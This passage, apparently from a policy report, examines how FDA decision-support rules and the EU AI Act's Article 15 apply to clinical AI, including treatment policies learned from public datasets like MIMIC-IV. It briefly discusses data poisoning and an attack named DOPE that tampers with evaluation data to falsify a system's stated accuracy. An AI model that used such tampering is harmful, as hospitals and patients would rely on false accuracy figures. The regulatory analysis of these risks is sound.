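Some treatment advice does not go through device review at all. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises the first criterion.
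- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the reasons for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that the FDA also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says time-critical decision support is a device. The two readings are compatible if urgency still counts under the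 fourth criterion, since a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the reasons for the software's recommendation.

A neural network that chose vasopressor doses from hourly readings would probably still count as a medical device, because a doctor could not easily check its reasoning at the bedside. A short rule based on a few chart values might be exempt, even if researchers had derived it from altered records. The doctor could confirm that the rule applied to the patient, but not that the data behind it were genuine. A doctor who read about the rule in a journal and followed it would not be using any software.

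Hospitals that build their own models are another difficult case. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that such models should not count as commercial devices but should still be regulated. The proposal matters for treatment policies because much of the research on shared patient data takes place at academic centres.

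### What the EU's AI Act requires

The fifth paragraph of *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires the security measures for high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it describes as attempts to manipulate the training data. It also requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. An employee who falsifies records they are allowed to edit may not count as an unauthorised third party, but the data poisoning requirement is not limited to outsiders.

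Article 15 requires makers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it does not specifically mention tampering with evaluation data. An attack like DOPE could make the stated accuracy false without changing the training data or the policy, and a hospital that relied on the instructions would have no reason to doubt the figure.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI systems covered by existing product law, including medical devices. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

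The requirements could also change before they take effect. A new paragraph of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, allows the Commission to limit the application of Article 15 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make medical-device law the main framework for these products. If that proposal passes, protection against poisoning will depend largely on what device law requires.

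### Do any of these rules cover public research data?

None of these rules makes the maintainers of a public research database responsible for preventing tampering just because a company might later use the data. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists importers, distributors and manufacturers, among others, but not people who publish datasets. The Act also exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so it would not normally apply to an academic group that learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC-IV and only published the results.

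The rules apply to the data indirectly, when a company turns the trained policy into a product. The company then has to account for the data used to train the policy, perhaps years after someone altered them. Matching checksums would not prove that the data were accurate when first released.
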